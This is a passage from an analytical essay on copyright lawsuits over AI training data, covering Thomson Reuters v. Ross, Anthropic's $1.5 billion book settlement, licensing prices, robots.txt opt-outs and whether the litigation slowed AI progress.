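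*Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) goes through the court's reasoning on each fair use factor. Ross argued that its customers never saw a headnote, because the headnotes were only used in training. The court considered the purpose of the product as well. Ross used headnotes to help lawyers find law, as Westlaw does, so its use was "minimally transformative, at best". Ross could have written its questions from the free judicial opinions instead, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying". Ross had taken less than a tenth of 1% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but this didn't help its case, since each headnote is a complete work. Only the nature of the work favoured Ross, slightly, because headnotes are mostly factual. Market harm counted against Ross because it was building a substitute for Westlaw.

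The Third Circuit was careful to limit its ruling. Its opinion states that Ross's system "was not a generative AI" and calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Bibas had likewise written that "only non-generative AI is before me today", according to JD Supra's *What Thomson Reuters v. Ross Does and Doesn’t Say About Fair Use*. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reads the appeal ruling as ending fair use wherever a market for training data exists or is emerging. That reading is much broader than the holding and closer to the view of Bibas, who counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, according to Tech Policy Press' *Thomson Reuters v Ross Provides Insight*.

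The method could still matter to chatbot developers. If a court asks what the finished product is for, a newspaper can argue that a chatbot that answers questions about the news has the same purpose. The novelist's argument is weaker, because few people use Tamarack's model as a substitute for her novels, although some may ask it to write one. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, presents the view of a group representing copyright owners. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got an earlier step wrong. Under the merger doctrine, copyright doesn't protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, and there may be few ways to summarise a point of law.

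The question was still unsettled on 5 November 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). The next important ruling will probably come from New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is handling a group of suits against OpenAI, including one by the *New York Times*. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, calls it the latest and most important opportunity to resolve the issue. OpenAI has asked Stein to rule without a trial.

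Copyright Alliance (2026) opposes that request in a brief that relies partly on *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, a 1994 ruling by the appeals court above Stein. Texaco's scientists had photocopied journal articles, and the court counted the publishers' lost licence fees as harm because a working system for buying licences already existed. The Alliance argues that robust markets for AI training licences exist too. If Stein agrees, every licence a developer buys will make it harder for developers to claim that unlicensed copying is fair use, which gives them a reason to buy fewer.

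### $1.5 billion for 480,000 books

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirated books, and in July 2025 he let the authors sue on behalf of a class. The class covered about 480,000 works, far fewer than the seven million files in the library, because many files were duplicates or copies of works that had not been registered in time. American copyright owners can claim statutory damages only if they register their works promptly.

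Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a work, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. The table shows the total for the same works at other points in the statutory damages range.

| Damages per work | When a court could award it | Total for 480,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | Normal minimum | $360 million |
| About $3,000 | The settlement | $1.5 billion |
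| $30,000 | Maximum without wilful infringement | $14.4 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum for wilful infringement | $72 billion |

Anthropic had just raised $13 billion from investors when it settled, and its revenue was running at about $5 billion a year. The $1.5 billion settlement equaled nearly an eighth of the new money. In February 2026 the company announced that it had raised another $30 billion and that revenue had reached a rate of $14 billion a year. The settlement equals 5% of that funding round, or less than six weeks' revenue at the new rate.

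Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files, but it kept its models. The settlement covers only past conduct and gives Anthropic no licence to train on the books in future, but under Alsup's ruling Anthropic doesn't need one for books it has bought.

### Why nobody had to prove a loss

Because the authors could claim statutory damages, they didn't have to show that Anthropic's downloads had cost them a single sale. The company's own file lists could show the copying, and a jury would then have chosen a figure within the range. Suppose Anthropic's lawyers saw a four in five chance of the $750 minimum and a one in five chance of $30,000 a book. The expected bill was

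$$0.8 \times \$0.36\text{ billion} + 0.2 \times \$14.4\text{ billion} \approx \$3.2\text{ billion}$$

so paying $1.5 billion was a good deal even though the most likely award was far lower. An appeal might not have saved the company either. A defendant that wants to postpone payment while it appeals normally has to post a bond for roughly the full amount, and $14.4 billion was more than Anthropic had just raised.

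Weil's proposal for punitive damages in near-miss cases conflicts with the Supreme Court's general limit on punitive damages, which is a single-digit multiple of compensatory damages. Anthropic's settlement came to $3,000 for a pirated copy of a book that costs $10 second-hand, or about 300 times the price it avoided paying. Parties can settle for any amount, but a jury could have awarded much more, because Congress set the range for statutory damages and courts have traditionally given those awards more latitude than punitive ones.

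Class actions also work much better for copyright claims than for personal injury claims. Anthropic did the same thing to every book in the class, but the families suing chatbot makers can't combine their claims as easily because each death has its own causes. Copyright suits in American courts can therefore threaten a developer's survival more readily than suits over users' deaths.

That threat is strong but easy to avoid, since second-hand copies of all 480,000 books would cost only about $5 million, not counting scanning. A developer that has read Alsup's opinion will buy the books and train the same model. Anthropic had started buying books some months before the authors sued, so the suit can't have caused its change of method, though fear of such a suit may have.

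Other copyright owners have copied the authors' approach. In January 2026 music publishers accused Anthropic of pirating more than 20,000 songs and asked for over $3 billion, based on the maximum of $150,000 per song. John Carreyrou, the journalist who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, and several other writers rejected the class settlement and separately sued six AI companies. Mills reports that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October 2026, alleging, among other things, that it had got around technical protections. All of these complaints concern how developers obtained their data, which a developer with enough money can usually obtain lawfully.

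### Destroyed models and European courts

No court appears to have ordered a developer to destroy a model because it infringed copyright. An American judge would probably first have to find that the model's weights contain copies of the plaintiff's work, and Lemley and Cooper say that US courts haven't yet confronted that question. They expect courts to find a copy only if someone can extract the work fairly easily. (Lemley has represented the defendants in both *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, though he had no clients in July 2026.) If they are right, an order would depend on which books a model had memorised well, and a developer could reduce the risk by removing duplicate copies from its training data, since models tend to memorise text that appears there often.

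Destroying models is possible in practice. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo app developer Everalbum delete facial recognition models that it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. That was a consumer protection case, and Everalbum agreed to the order.

Warner Music settled its suit against the music generator Suno in November 2025. Suno said it would launch models trained on licensed music in 2026 and then retire its existing ones. Its rival Udio had settled with Universal Music a month earlier and stopped letting users download the songs they made.

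Two European courts disagreed about whether a model's weights can infringe copyright, but they heard different evidence. In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The model reproduced the lyrics nearly word for word in response to simple prompts, so the court concluded that it contained them and ordered OpenAI to stop infringing. The High Court in London found that Stable Diffusion had learned from Getty's pictures without storing them. Neither ruling settled the law in its country, because the Munich judgment was open to appeal and the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025.

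Since August 2025, European rules have required developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data, as *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (Kochetkov, 2025) explains. Developers have until August 2027 to publish the summary for models that were already on the market. Britain has been considering a similar opt-out rule. A government consultation drew more than 11,500 responses, with 88% of respondents favouring compulsory licensing and 3% supporting the opt-out, which the government had preferred. Kochetkov describes this as something like a public mandate, but people chose whether to respond, and those who earn money from copyright had the most reason to.

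### What developers pay for licences

Most licensing deals are secret, but journalists have reported prices for some of the larger ones.

| Deal | Reported price | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit and Google, 2024 | $60 million a year | Users' posts |
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | Over $250 million for five years | Current and past articles |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft, 2024 | $5,000 a book for three years, half of it for the author | Selected older non-fiction |
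| *New York Times* and Amazon, 2025 | $20 million to $25 million a year | Articles and recipes |

At the HarperCollins price of $5,000 each, licensing the 480,000 books in Anthropic's settlement for three years would cost $2.4 billion. By this rough estimate, Anthropic paid less for pirating the books than it might have paid to license them, though HarperCollins offered only some of its books, and a developer that wanted half a million would surely bargain for a lower price. Both sums are hundreds of times the price of buying the books used. At least while Alsup's reasoning stands, authors who hope to charge for training have to compete with used copies, which developers can buy and train on without a license.

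It is hard to tell how many of these deals the suits caused. OpenAI had signed agreements with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer before the *New York Times* sued it in December 2023. Developers might pay for a live feed of new articles, or for permission to display them in a chatbot's answers, even if every court ruled that training was fair use.

### Websites that block crawlers

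Owners can also try to keep their work out of training sets without going to court. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to avoid certain pages. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined these files and the terms of service for about 14,000 web domains that were sources for three large public collections of training text. In one year, more than 5% of all the text in the best-known collection, C4, became fully off limits under robots.txt. Among C4's most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was more than 28%.

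The study measured how much website owners wanted to restrict rather than how much data developers lost, because a crawler can ignore robots.txt and a developer that downloaded a website in 2022 still has the text. It also has no comparison group of websites that AI companies did not crawl, so it can't show whether owners blocked crawlers because of lawsuits, news about chatbots or annoyance at heavy traffic.

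*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan et al., 2025) provides better evidence on how the missing data would affect models. It compares small models, with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with and without the websites that had opted out by January 2025. Leaving out those websites made almost no difference to general knowledge, but leaving out major publishers made models worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine.

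De la Rosa and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Norwegian with help from Norway's national library. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) found that copyrighted newspapers and non-fiction books improved the models, while fiction may have made them slightly worse. The tests mostly measured knowledge and reading comprehension, so they might have missed what a model learns from novels. But if a rule requiring permission mainly removed novels from training data, it might have little effect on most developers' products or on the abilities that make people worry about dangerous AI.

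In *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal and colleagues gathered eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text and used only that text to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as the 7-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2, which Meta had trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text. The Common Pile models did better on knowledge and code than on tests of everyday common sense.

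This partly answers Willison's 2024 complaint that nobody had built a good model from openly licensed data. But the Llama models in the comparison were about two years old, and by 2025 leading developers were training on 15 trillion tokens or more. Open data seems good enough at small scale, but none of these experiments tested whether there is enough of it for a frontier model. All three also studied only training on text, not reinforcement learning.

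### Whether the suits slowed AI

AI progress has not visibly slowed since the first big copyright suits over AI training in early 2023. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored about 39% that year, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 92% in November 2025. Epoch AI, which combines many such tests into one index, estimated in December 2025 that the best models had been improving nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Developers didn't use less text either. Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion tokens and released it in July 2023, the month authors sued it in *Kadrey*. Nine months later it released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion.

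These figures don't rule out an effect from the suits. Investment in AI rose enormously over the same years and could have hidden a modest delay. To measure that delay, a researcher would need to compare developers that faced copyright suits with similar ones that didn't, but every large American developer has faced them or could expect to. Japan's copyright law is friendlier to developers, but developers there also differ in money, chips and staff.

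A rough calculation can at least suggest how large the effect of the biggest payment might be. Suppose Anthropic would otherwise have spent the whole $1.5 billion on computing power, that this made its budget 5% smaller, and that the budget triples every year. The payment would set the company back by

$$\frac{\ln(1/0.95)}{\ln 3} \approx 0.047\text{ years}$$

or about 17 days. An award of $14.4 billion in 2025 would have been another matter, since it might have closed the company or forced a sale. Either could have handed its staff and models to a competitor rather than slowed the field.

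The suits have probably made developers disclose less about their training data. In its paper on the first Llama model, Meta listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, among its sources, and writers who sued the company used that in their complaint. In its paper on Llama 2, Meta said little more than that the data was publicly available. Developers had commercial reasons for secrecy too, but a company that expects a claim for every book on its list has good reason not to publish the list. This secrecy makes it harder for safety researchers and other outsiders to work out what a model has learned, including whether its training data included anything dangerous.

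Copyright has changed products most in music. Three companies own most popular recordings, so a developer can't easily do without the recordings of a company that refuses to license them. Buying second-hand CDs doesn't avoid the problem if the labels can show that the songs the developer's model generates compete with theirs. Suno and Udio were also far smaller than Anthropic or Meta, and either their size or the concentrated ownership of music could explain why they gave way. Neither factor applies much to the developer of a frontier language model, which can use works from millions of owners and has billions of dollars to pay those who sue.
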